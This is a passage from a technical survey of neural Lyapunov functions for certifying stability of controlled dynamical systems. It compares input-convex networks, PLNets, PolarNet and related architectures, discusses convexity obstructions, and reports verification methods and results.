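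The clip may also have made training harder. The ICNNs needed three to five rounds on average, whereas the PLNet almost always passed on the first. The unrestricted network with the same clip needed the most rounds on both systems. This fits the argument above that training must first shrink the flat region until it lies within the omitted neighbourhood.

With five runs per candidate, only some of these gaps are clear. On the pendulum, the PLNet beat the quadratic by about 14 standard errors, but the quadratic beat the 1-norm ICNN by little more than one. The comparison that comes closest to isolating the effect of convexity is between that ICNN and the unrestricted network with the same clip and norm. It gives weak evidence in favour of convexity, because the ICNN did better by about two standard errors on the pendulum and by less than one on path tracking.

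### Bound propagation

Mixed-integer programs become slow as networks and state spaces grow. α,β-CROWN, the verifier that Li and colleagues describe, instead bounds every operation above and below by linear functions and combines these into one linear bound for the whole expression. For a ReLU with input t between −2 and 3, the upper line is 0.6(t + 2), and the lower line is αt for any α between 0 and 1. At t = 0 the upper line is 1.2 above the ReLU. If the combined bound is too loose to prove the condition, the verifier halves the box of states and retries on each half, where the lines fit more closely. A graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of boxes at once.

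The bounds on V(x⁺) and V(x) remain functions of x until the last step, which bounds their difference much more tightly than separate ranges do. For example, if V(x) = |x| and x⁺ = x/2 for x between 1 and 2, separate ranges give V(x⁺) ≤ 1 and V(x) ≥ 1. The difference V(x⁺) − V(x) is then at most 0, which doesn't prove a strict decrease. Keeping x as a variable gives a difference of x/2 − x = −x/2, which is at most −0.5.

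An ICNN again gives a tight bound only from below. Because the hidden-path weights are non-negative, the lower bound on V(x) uses only the lower lines of the ReLUs. Setting the slope α of these lines to 1 for units that are active at a given state and 0 for the others gives the network's tangent plane at that state. The upper bound on V(x⁺) uses the upper lines, which are looser.

Li and colleagues also check a weaker condition, which requires V to decrease only inside a sublevel set. For every state x in a box B with V(x) < ρ, the next state x⁺ must stay in B and satisfy V(x⁺) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x), where κ is positive and ρ is a chosen level. Because the condition keeps x⁺ in B, the certified region can extend to the boundary of B. They warn that requiring decrease over the whole box, as Ledesma Martin and Pauli do, often fails even when a valid certificate exists.

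### Training with the verifier's own bounds

Counterexample-guided training removes violations but doesn't tighten the verifier's bounds, so the final check can be slow. *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2024) trains on boxes instead of points. For each box, the loss includes a guaranteed upper bound on the violation anywhere inside it. The bound is differentiable in the weights, so gradient descent can lower it. After each epoch, the method splits each failing box in two. Another loss term pushes V below ρ at more states until the region reaches a chosen size. The final check can start from the boxes that training produced.

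Two of their test problems use the same boxes and input limits as those of Ledesma Martin and Pauli. On the pendulum, the certified region had an area of 505 (88% of the box), compared with 152 for the best PLNet run before expansion. On path tracking, the areas were 20.8 and 15.1. V was an unrestricted network, and its positivity came from the formula. A different loss and a weaker condition therefore changed the area more than the choice of architecture did. How an ICNN would perform with this training is unknown.

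The largest problem Shi and colleagues verified was a planar drone whose controller receives only sensor readings, so the eight state variables include estimation errors. Verification took 0.8 hours, against 8.9 hours for the best earlier method, and the verified region was 164 times as large but still filled only about 0.1% of the box. For the six-state version, whose controller receives the full state, verification took 49 seconds and the region filled about 1% of the box.

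### How far verification reaches

The main obstacle is the number of state variables, but the difficulty also depends on the system. *Hyperlyve* (Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues, 2026) handles continuous-time systems by listing the linear pieces of a ReLU network V. On each piece ∇V is constant, so only the dynamics in ∇V·f are nonlinear, and the positivity of V needs checking only at the corners of the pieces. The method certified V for a ten-state model of an epidemic spreading through a network in 77 seconds, including training. α,β-CROWN timed out after an hour on these networks from seven states upwards. A robot arm with only four states took 53 minutes.

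They also prove that verifying such a V is co-NP-complete. A violation is easy to confirm once found, but no known polynomial-time algorithm can rule out violations in every case. For an ICNN candidate, only the decrease condition requires a search for violations.

If the network is smooth, the proof can use bounds on its higher derivatives. Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026), in *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks*, limit how steep V can be and bound its second and third derivatives, which gives tighter estimates on each box than using slopes alone. Their method also allows for disturbances. Proving decrease for an eight-state robot arm took about 9.5 hours on a graphics processor, and about 5.1 hours when the steepness limit was halved.

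| Work | Largest system | States | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ledesma Martin and Pauli | pendulum, vehicle | 2 | 1 to 6 minutes, with training |
| Shi and colleagues | drone with sensor readings only | 8 | 0.8 hours, after 2 hours of training |
| Wei and colleagues | robot arm | 8 | 9.5 hours for the decrease condition |
| Yarbrough and colleagues | epidemic on a network | 10 | 77 seconds, with training |

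These proofs also exclude different regions around the equilibrium. Yarbrough and colleagues exclude a box that extends 10⁻⁶ in each direction, and report that the three tools they compared with theirs exclude radii of roughly 10⁻⁴ to 0.1. Wei and colleagues exclude a ball because a persistent disturbance can keep the state from settling at the origin.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) describes a stability benchmark in which V must decrease on randomly chosen rings between two of its level sets. The system is a planar drone whose equations are replaced by a small ReLU network, so a solved instance proves stability for that network and not for the drone's own dynamics.

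None of the three studies with larger systems used an ICNN for V. Of the studies here, only Ledesma Martin and Pauli's comparison, which uses two-state systems, fully checks the decrease condition for ICNN candidates.

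## When does a stable system have no convex Lyapunov function, and what can be used instead?

Some stable systems have no convex Lyapunov function, so no ICNN can certify them, however large it is. The simplest obstacle is a state at which the velocity points straight away from the equilibrium. Jongeneel and Schwan start from the inequality ∇V(x)·x ≥ V(x), which holds for every smooth convex candidate and makes V decrease along ẋ = −x. If f(x) = λx at some x ≠ 0, with λ ≥ 0, then

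∇V(x)·f(x) = λ∇V(x)·x ≥ 0,

so V does not decrease at x. A system with such a state has no smooth convex Lyapunov function.

In a globally stable system with one state variable, the state never moves away from the equilibrium. If it did, it could return only through the point it left, where it would move outward again. With two or more variables, a trajectory can move outward for a while and then curve back.

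By the same inequality, V decreases along the trajectories of ẋ = s·f(x) − (1 − s)x for every s between 0 and 1, so f can be continuously deformed into −x without losing stability. Any two systems with convex Lyapunov functions can therefore be deformed into each other through ẋ = −x, even if their Lyapunov functions differ. Averaging the two systems directly may not preserve stability. For example, the matrices [−1, 10; 0, −1] and [−1, 0; 10, −1] are both stable, but their average has the eigenvalue 4.

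### A spiral with an outward push

The example of Jongeneel and Schwan is ẋ = Ax + h(x)·(1, 1), with

A = [−0.1, 1; −1, −0.1] and h(x) = 10·(e^(−100‖x − p‖²) − e^(−50)), where p = (0.5, 0.5).

Without h, every trajectory spirals slowly into the origin. The function h is almost 10 at p and nearly zero more than 0.3 away from it, so a state that passes close to p receives a strong push up and to the right, then spirals in again.

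At x = (0.51, 0.45), Ax is (0.399, −0.555) and h(x) is 10·e^(−0.26) ≈ 7.71. The velocity is therefore about (8.11, 7.16), or 15.9 times x.

These numbers are rounded, but the argument needs the velocity to be an exact multiple of x. This happens exactly when x₁² + x₂² = h(x)(x₁ − x₂). At (0.5, 0.5) the left side is 0.5 and the right side is 0. At (0.53, 0.43) the left side is 0.47 and the right side is 0.56. By continuity the two sides are equal somewhere on the segment between these points, and the velocity points outward there because h is large.

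The evidence that the origin is globally stable is numerical. Jongeneel and Schwan varied the factor 10 and found that the origin stays globally stable until the factor reaches about 11.28, where a closed orbit appears.

### The version for control

A system with an input has a smooth convex control Lyapunov function only if, at every x ≠ 0, some input u gives a velocity f(x, u) that is not a non-negative multiple of x. For linear systems, Jongeneel and Schwan show that this condition follows from the Hautus test, a standard check of whether a controller can stabilise the system.

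The condition excludes few systems when inputs are unlimited. Suppose ẋ = f(x) + B(x)u and every u gives an outward velocity at x. Then B(x)u is parallel to x for every u, and a large enough input of the right sign would turn the velocity inward unless B(x) = 0. The condition can therefore fail only at a state where the input has no effect. This happens in the paper's example, ẋ₁ = x₁u and ẋ₂ = x₁x₂u, where states with x₁ = 0 never move. That system has no control Lyapunov function, convex or not.

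### Passing the test is not enough

The condition is necessary but not sufficient. Jongeneel and Schwan call it weak and leave one case open, the system ẋ = −x + xy, ẏ = −y, which has the Lyapunov function log(1 + x²) + y² but no polynomial Lyapunov function. This system satisfies the condition, because an outward velocity would require −y = λy with λ > 0, hence y = 0, and then −x = λx, hence x = 0.

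To see that it has no convex Lyapunov function either, suppose V were one. Take a sublevel set of V that contains (0, 6), and let S be the part of it with y ≥ 0. S is convex and bounded, and no trajectory leaves it, because V never increases along a trajectory and y never changes sign. Let X be the largest value of x in S, attained at (X, b) with b ≥ 0. Since S is convex, it also contains the midpoint of (X, b) and (0, 6), which is (X/2, y₀) with y₀ = 3 + b/2.

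Starting from there, the explicit solution gives

x = (X/2)·e^(y₀ − 1)/y₀

at the moment when y = 1. Since y₀ is at least 3, the factor e^(y₀ − 1)/y₀ is at least 2.46. So x reaches at least 1.23X, which is outside S, and this is a contradiction.

The argument uses only the shape of the sublevel sets, so it also rules out quasiconvex candidates. The sublevel set of log(1 + x²) + y² whose boundary passes through (0, 6) shows how far from convex these sets must be. It extends along the x axis to about x = 66 million, in a spike that keeps getting thinner.

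The function log(1 + x²) + y² increases along every ray from the origin. The test of Jongeneel and Schwan therefore could not have shown that this system has no convex Lyapunov function, because their proof uses convexity only to get ∇V·x ≥ 0. For the same reason, a system that fails the test has no smooth Lyapunov function that increases along rays, convex or not.

Even when a convex Lyapunov function V exists, it can certify only convex regions, because each certified region is a sublevel set {x | V(x) ≤ c} of a convex function. If the region of attraction is not convex, as for Harting and colleagues' Van der Pol oscillators, V can certify at most a convex part of it around the equilibrium.

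### An ICNN in other coordinates

If a stable system has no convex Lyapunov function in x, the ICNN can be applied to y = F(x), where F is an invertible map. The obstruction then depends on the velocity in the new coordinates, which is the Jacobian matrix of F times f(x). Training F is a search for coordinates in which the system never moves straight outward.

For the system above, a change of coordinates makes the Lyapunov function convex. Let F(x, y) = (s(x), y), where s(x) = √log(1 + x²) for x ≥ 0 and −√log(1 + x²) for x < 0. F is smooth and invertible, and the Lyapunov function log(1 + x²) + y² equals ‖F(x, y)‖², which is a convex quadratic in the new coordinates.

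Coordinates in which a stable system has a convex Lyapunov function almost always exist. Jongeneel and Schwan cite a 1999 theorem by Grüne, Sontag and Wirth that if V is a smooth Lyapunov function for a globally asymptotically stable origin, some invertible map T satisfies V(T(y)) = ½‖y‖², which is convex in y. The 1999 paper excluded systems with 4 or 5 state variables because the proof has to deform the level sets of V smoothly into spheres. Perelman's proof of the Poincaré conjecture later removed the exception for 4.

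T is smooth away from the origin. Jongeneel and Schwan describe it as continuously differentiable everywhere, but that can fail at the origin. For V = x⁴, the new coordinate has to be y = √2·x|x|. Its slope is zero at the origin, so the inverse map has infinite slope there.

Manek and Kolter proposed a candidate of this kind:

V(x) = σ(g(F(x)) − g(F(0))) + ε‖x‖².

It has a gap, because the network term is convex in y and the quadratic is convex in x. Each has a single stationary point, but their sum can have more. Take g(y) = ‖y‖², F(x) = (x₁, x₂ − 5 sin x₁), ε = 1 and a plain ReLU for σ, which changes nothing here because g is never negative. Then

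V(x) = 2x₁² + x₂² + (x₂ − 5 sin x₁)².

The derivative of V in x₂ vanishes when x₂ = 2.5 sin x₁. Substituting this into the derivative in x₁ and setting the result to zero gives 4x₁ + 12.5 sin 2x₁ = 0. Besides x₁ = 0, this equation has the solutions x₁ ≈ 1.90 and x₁ ≈ 2.64. The first gives a saddle near (1.90, 2.37), where V ≈ 18.4, and the second gives another local minimum near (2.64, 1.21), where V ≈ 16.8. Because the gradient of V is zero at these points, no continuous-time system can make V decrease there, and the stability projection would divide by zero.

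Adding the quadratic in the new coordinates closes the gap:

V(x) = σ(g(F(x)) − g(F(0))) + ε‖F(x) − F(0)‖².

The function V(x) = H(F(x)) applies a convex candidate H, centred at F(0), to the output of an invertible map F. Its gradient is the transposed Jacobian of F times ∇H(F(x)), so if the Jacobian is invertible everywhere, the gradient is zero only at x = 0. Invertibility of F alone does not guarantee this. For example, F(x) = (x − 1)³ is invertible, but its slope is zero at x = 1, so V has a stationary point there.

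Nesterov, Arend Torres and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Invariances with Generalised Input-Convex Neural Networks*, proved the general result that if h is injective with a differentiable inverse, f is convex and g is strictly increasing, then every stationary point of g(f(h(x))) is a global minimum. They wanted connected level sets for exploring data, not stability proofs.

When they trained an ICNN and standard invertible layers together, however, training often got stuck in local optima or produced needlessly complicated maps that extrapolated poorly. They regularised the map by building it into a variational autoencoder, which added noise.

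The certified regions can now be nonconvex. Suppose a system satisfies ẏ = −y(1 − ‖y‖²/9) in the coordinates y = F(x) from the sine example. Its region of attraction is the set where ‖F(x)‖ < 3, and V = ‖F(x)‖² certifies all of it. This set contains (0, 0) and (2.9, 1.2) but not their midpoint, so no convex V can certify a region containing both points.

### Polyak-Łojasiewicz networks

If F is flexible enough, the convex function can be as simple as a squared norm. Wang, Dvijotham and Manchester (2024), in *Monotone, Bi-Lipschitz, and Polyak-Łojasiewicz Networks*, built the PLNet on this idea:

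V(x) = ½‖G(x) − G(0)‖², with μ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖G(x) − G(x′)‖ ≤ ν‖x − x′‖ for all x and x′.

The designer fixes the constants μ and ν, with 0 < μ ≤ ν, before training. Wang and colleagues designed PLNets to learn cost functions with a single minimum that is easy to find. They thought requiring convexity was too strict for this purpose. *Learning Stable and Passive Neural Differential Equations* (2024) proposed using PLNets as Lyapunov functions.

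G alternates two kinds of layer. An orthogonal layer rotates or reflects its input and adds a constant, which leaves all distances unchanged. A residual layer adds a network to a multiple of its input. With one hidden layer it is

R(x) = μx + UᵀΛσ(Ux + b),

where Λ is a diagonal matrix of positive numbers and the slope of σ lies between 0 and 1. The Jacobian of R is μI + UᵀΛDU, where I is the identity and D is the diagonal matrix of the slopes of σ at x. The second term is symmetric, with eigenvalues between 0 and the largest eigenvalue of UᵀΛU. If that eigenvalue is at most ν − μ, the eigenvalues of the Jacobian lie between μ and ν, so R stretches every distance by a factor between μ and ν.

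Residual layers with several hidden layers must satisfy a matrix inequality instead. Wang and colleagues compute the weights from free parameters so that the inequality holds for any parameter values, which allows ordinary gradient descent without clipping. The stretching factors of successive layers multiply, so two residual layers, each with factors between about 0.71 and 1.41, give a G with factors between 0.5 and 2.

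The orthogonal layers add flexibility without adding any stretching. A residual layer can turn a displacement by at most the angle whose cosine is μ/ν, which is less than 90 degrees, but a rotation can turn it by any angle. These networks have roughly 1.5 times as many parameters as bi-Lipschitz networks of the same size that use spectral normalisation, an older way of limiting how much each layer stretches.

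The bounds on G carry over to V. Setting x′ = 0 gives

(μ²/2)‖x‖² ≤ V(x) ≤ (ν²/2)‖x‖².

The gradient of V is the transposed Jacobian of G times G(x) − G(0), and the Jacobian stretches every vector by at least μ and at most ν. Therefore

μ²‖x‖ ≤ ‖∇V(x)‖ ≤ ν²‖x‖ and ‖∇V(x)‖² ≥ 2μ²V(x).

The last inequality is the Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition, which gives the network its name. It means V can't be nearly flat where it is well above its minimum. A PLNet's bounds are known before training starts, unlike an ICNN candidate's upper bound.

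A PLNet need not be convex. With one state variable, let G have slope 2 up to x = 1 and slope ½ beyond it. The slope of V then drops from 4 to 1 at x = 1. With more variables, V can even fall along a ray from the origin. For the map with the sine, ‖F(x)‖² falls from about 21 at (1.45, 0.6) to 8.4 at (2.9, 1.2). That map scales distances by factors between 0.19 and 5.2, so it satisfies the two-sided bounds. The outward-velocity condition therefore does not apply to PLNets.

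### What the two-sided bounds exclude

If V decreases along a trajectory and lies between the two quadratics, then ‖x(t)‖ ≤ (ν/μ)‖x(0)‖ at all later times. A PLNet can therefore certify only systems in which ‖x(t)‖ never exceeds ν/μ times its initial value.

The system ẋ = −x + xy, ẏ = −y violates this limit. The trajectory from (1, 10) described earlier reaches about 80 times its starting distance from the origin, so ν/μ would have to be at least 80. This ratio grows without bound as the starting value of y increases, so no PLNet certifies the system globally.

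The limit can also be fatal close to the equilibrium. Consider

ẋ₁ = x₂, ẋ₂ = −x₁³ − x₂³.

The energy ½x₂² + ¼x₁⁴ falls at the rate x₂⁴, so LaSalle's theorem shows that the origin is globally stable. A trajectory starting at (0, s) with small s loses almost no energy before it turns back at x₁ ≈ 1.19√s. For s = 0.0001 that is about 119 times the starting distance, and the ratio grows without bound as s shrinks. Neither a PLNet nor the smoothed ICNN candidate can certify this system on any neighbourhood of the origin, because both lie between two multiples of ‖x‖², which would keep the ratio bounded.

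PLNets are also harder to verify than ICNNs with the 1-norm, because their squared norm makes the solver's objective quadratic. However, they had the largest certified areas within the training box in the comparison by Ledesma Martin and Pauli.

### Learning a PLNet together with a controller

Pauli and Barreau use a PLNet for V and train it with the controller described earlier, a linear feedback plus a correction. To find out what to change, they compare the closed loop f_cl with a stable copy of itself. With n = ∇V/‖∇V‖, the copy is

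f̂_cl = f_cl − n·ReLU(n·f_cl + ω).

The stability projection turns f_cl into a copy that is globally stable for every setting of the weights. The function ω, a second PLNet, sets how fast the state must cross the level sets of V. The distance between f_cl and the copy is e = ReLU(n·f_cl + ω), the amount by which f_cl falls short of that speed, and training minimises e².

When e is zero, the real closed loop already decreases V at the rate ‖∇V‖ω. Since n has length one, scaling V down does not reduce the loss. The lower bound on ω stops training from reducing the required speed to zero. Training starts from V = xᵀPx, where P solves the Lyapunov equation for the linearised closed loop.

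On the real system, V̇ ≤ −‖∇V‖(ω − e), so the global guarantee described earlier holds if e < ω away from the origin. Pauli and Barreau did not formally verify this condition.

Besides the Van der Pol oscillator, they tested the unstable system ẋ₁ = x₂, ẋ₂ = x₁ + x₁³ − 0.2x₂ + u, training on states between −2 and 2. Linear feedback can't counteract the cubic term far from the origin. The table shows how many runs came to rest within 40 seconds, out of 12 that started inside the training square and 12 that started outside it. The energy and peak input include only successful runs from inside the square, which makes the linear feedback look better than it is.

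| Controller | Inside | Outside | Median energy | Peak input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear feedback | 4 | 4 | 3.5 | 4 |
| Sontag, quadratic V | 12 | 12 | 19.3 | 19.6 |
| Sontag, learned V | 12 | 12 | 43.3 | 45.2 |
| Quadratic program, quadratic V | 12 | 12 | 18.8 | 9.9 |
| Quadratic program, learned V | 12 | 12 | 16.7 | 12 |
| Trained with V | 12 | 12 | 16.9 | 18.1 |

The trained controller did about as well as the quadratic program and needs no optimisation while it runs. On the oscillator, cutting the initial scale of ω from 0.5 to 0.1 lowered the peak input from 8,614 to 45 but doubled the settling time. Dividing ω by 1 + ‖x‖ had a similar effect.

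However, neither system needs a non-convex V. In both, the input can cancel the nonlinear term, so a quadratic control Lyapunov function works globally. The experiments test the training method and include no ICNN for comparison.

### Networks that increase along every ray

Wang, Andersson and Tron (2024), in *Lyapunov Neural Network with Region of Attraction Search*, require V to increase along rays instead of being convex. Their candidate, for an equilibrium at the origin, is

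V(x) = Σ c_i·m_i(v_i·x) + λ|Rx|₁.

Each v_i is a fixed direction and each c_i is positive. Each m_i is a piecewise linear function of one number that is zero for negative arguments and strictly increasing for positive ones. Unlike an ICNN, m_i can be nonconvex, because its slope can decrease. For example, m(t) = ReLU(t) − 0.9·ReLU(t − 1) has slope 1 between t = 0 and t = 1 and slope 0.1 afterwards.

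For every setting of the weights, V is positive away from the origin, its only local minimum is at the origin, and each of its sublevel sets is star-shaped, meaning it contains the segment from the origin to each of its points. The 1-norm term can be dropped only if the origin lies in the interior of the convex hull of the directions v_i. The paper requires only that the origin lie in the hull, which is not quite enough. The directions (1, 0) and (−1, 0) satisfy that condition, but V then does not depend on x₂.

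This family can approximate log(1 + x²) + y², which no convex candidate can. The function is a sum of increasing functions of x, −x, y and −y, so a network with these four directions can approximate it. The outward-velocity condition still applies to the family. These networks certify discrete-time systems, where the condition is that no step may multiply a nonzero state by a factor λ ≥ 1.

The Lyapunov network is piecewise linear, so a mixed-integer linear program can check the decrease condition exactly when the dynamics are piecewise linear too. Wang, Andersson and Tron therefore replaced each system's equations with a trained ReLU network. Their proofs apply to that ReLU network, not to the original equations. They compared training times with those of an ordinary ReLU candidate that had a similar number of units.

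| System | State variables | Ordinary network (minutes) | Increasing along rays (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 2 | 97.2 | 24.3 |
| Path following | 2 | 45.1 | 4.8 |
| Third-order system | 3 | 21.4 | 10.1 |
| Cart and pole | 4 | 74.8 | 57.2 |

Part of the gain may come from having fewer conditions to check, since the ordinary network must also be verified to be positive. An ICNN would share this advantage, but the paper doesn't test one. Another procedure enlarges the certified region by training V so that the region contains a larger square, which took 250 minutes for the pendulum. All the tests used a single layer, with five to seven directions fixed in advance.

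### PolarNet

*PolarNet* also uses a squared norm, V(x) = ‖Ψ(x)‖², but puts no limits on how much Ψ stretches distances. Ψ is a chain of coupling layers. Each layer splits the state into two parts, a and b, leaves a unchanged and replaces b by

e^(s(a)) ∘ b + t(a),

where s and t are ordinary networks. To invert the layer, one subtracts t(a) and divides by e^(s(a)), which is never zero. The map with the sine is a coupling layer with s = 0 and t(a) = −5 sin a. In PolarNet, t uses tanh activations and no biases, so Ψ(0) = 0.

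For every setting of the weights, V is smooth and positive away from the origin, its sublevel sets are bounded, and its only stationary point is the origin. The construction splits the state into two parts, so it needs at least two state variables. A layer can multiply b by a small factor such as e^(−10), about 0.00005, so V can become nearly flat in some directions. A PLNet avoids this because it has a lower bound.

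The paper also proves a converse. If V has these properties and its matrix of second derivatives at the origin is invertible, then V = ‖Ψ‖² for some smooth invertible Ψ. The proof follows the gradient from each state x down to a small neighbourhood of the origin, where the Morse lemma provides coordinates in which V is a sum of squares. Ψ(x) has the direction of the endpoint in those coordinates and length √V(x).

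The paper calls the condition mild because an arbitrarily small change to V makes the matrix invertible, but the changed V may no longer decrease along trajectories. For ẋ₁ = x₂, ẋ₂ = −x₁³ − x₂³, no Lyapunov function satisfies the condition, because any that did would have to lie between two multiples of ‖x‖² near the origin. PolarNet can still approximate a valid V for this system, except close to the equilibrium.

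PolarNet also explains how an extra minimum can halt training. Suppose the controller brings the state to rest at a point P where ∇V = 0. Then V̇ = 0 at P, so the usual penalty max(0, V̇) is zero and gives training no signal to correct the controller, although the state never reaches the origin.

The PolarNet paper demonstrates this failure on a system with two state variables, designed so that the effect of one input changes sign as the state moves away from the origin. With an existing architecture, the Lyapunov function V developed several minima and the controller failed to bring some trajectories to the origin. With PolarNet and the same settings, the controller stabilised the whole region. In a separate test, PolarNet kept its single minimum even when trained to fit functions with several, while three other architectures reproduced the extra minima. Neither test included an ICNN. The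 paper describes PolarNet as the first Lyapunov architecture that guarantees a single stationary point, but ICNN candidates and PLNets already had this property.

### Quadratic forms that vary with the state

Cirrincione and Fagiolini (2026), in *Learned Lyapunov Certificates for Safe Residual Reinforcement Learning on Euler–Lagrange Systems*, use

V(x) = xᵀ(L(x)L(x)ᵀ + εI)x,

where a network outputs the lower-triangular matrix L(x). This V is at least ε‖x‖² for any weights. They also limit the weights and use tanh activations, which keeps L(x) bounded and gives an upper bound β‖x‖². With their typical values, ε = 0.001 and β ≈ 100, a certified state could still move to about 316 times its starting distance.

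They give the upper bound as a reason to avoid ICNNs, which they say grow without bound by design. But the smoothed ICNN candidate also has a quadratic upper bound, and limiting its weights would fix the constant there too. If nothing limits L(x), the quadratic form can reproduce any candidate above ε‖x‖², convex or not, by making the matrix a multiple of the identity, which contradicts their claim that ICNNs are strictly more expressive.

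A function of this form can have more than one stationary point. With one state variable, L(x) = 1/(1 + x²) and ε = 0.01, V is 0.26 at x = 1, 0.18 at x = 3 and 0.29 at x = 5, so it has a second minimum between 1 and 5.

Cirrincione and Fagiolini tested V on a simulated robot arm with two joints. A filter changes the motor torques as little as needed to make V decrease at a set rate, and a learned policy adds a correction to a classical adaptive controller. With a payload of 0.4 kg, near the centre of the training range, the tracking error was 0.247 radians, compared with 0.417 for the classical controller alone and 0.397 for the same system with a hand-derived V in the filter. But the learned system did 20 to 40% worse than the classical controller at payloads of 0.8 kg and above. With no payload and ordinary friction, its error was 22.1 radians, compared with 0.5 for the classical controller.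 The researchers trace that failure to states where ∇V is almost zero, because the filter divides by a quantity that approaches zero as ∇V does.

On a simulated seven-joint arm, the error was 0.165 radians, compared with 0.162 for a controller given the exact dynamics. No ICNN was tested on either arm.
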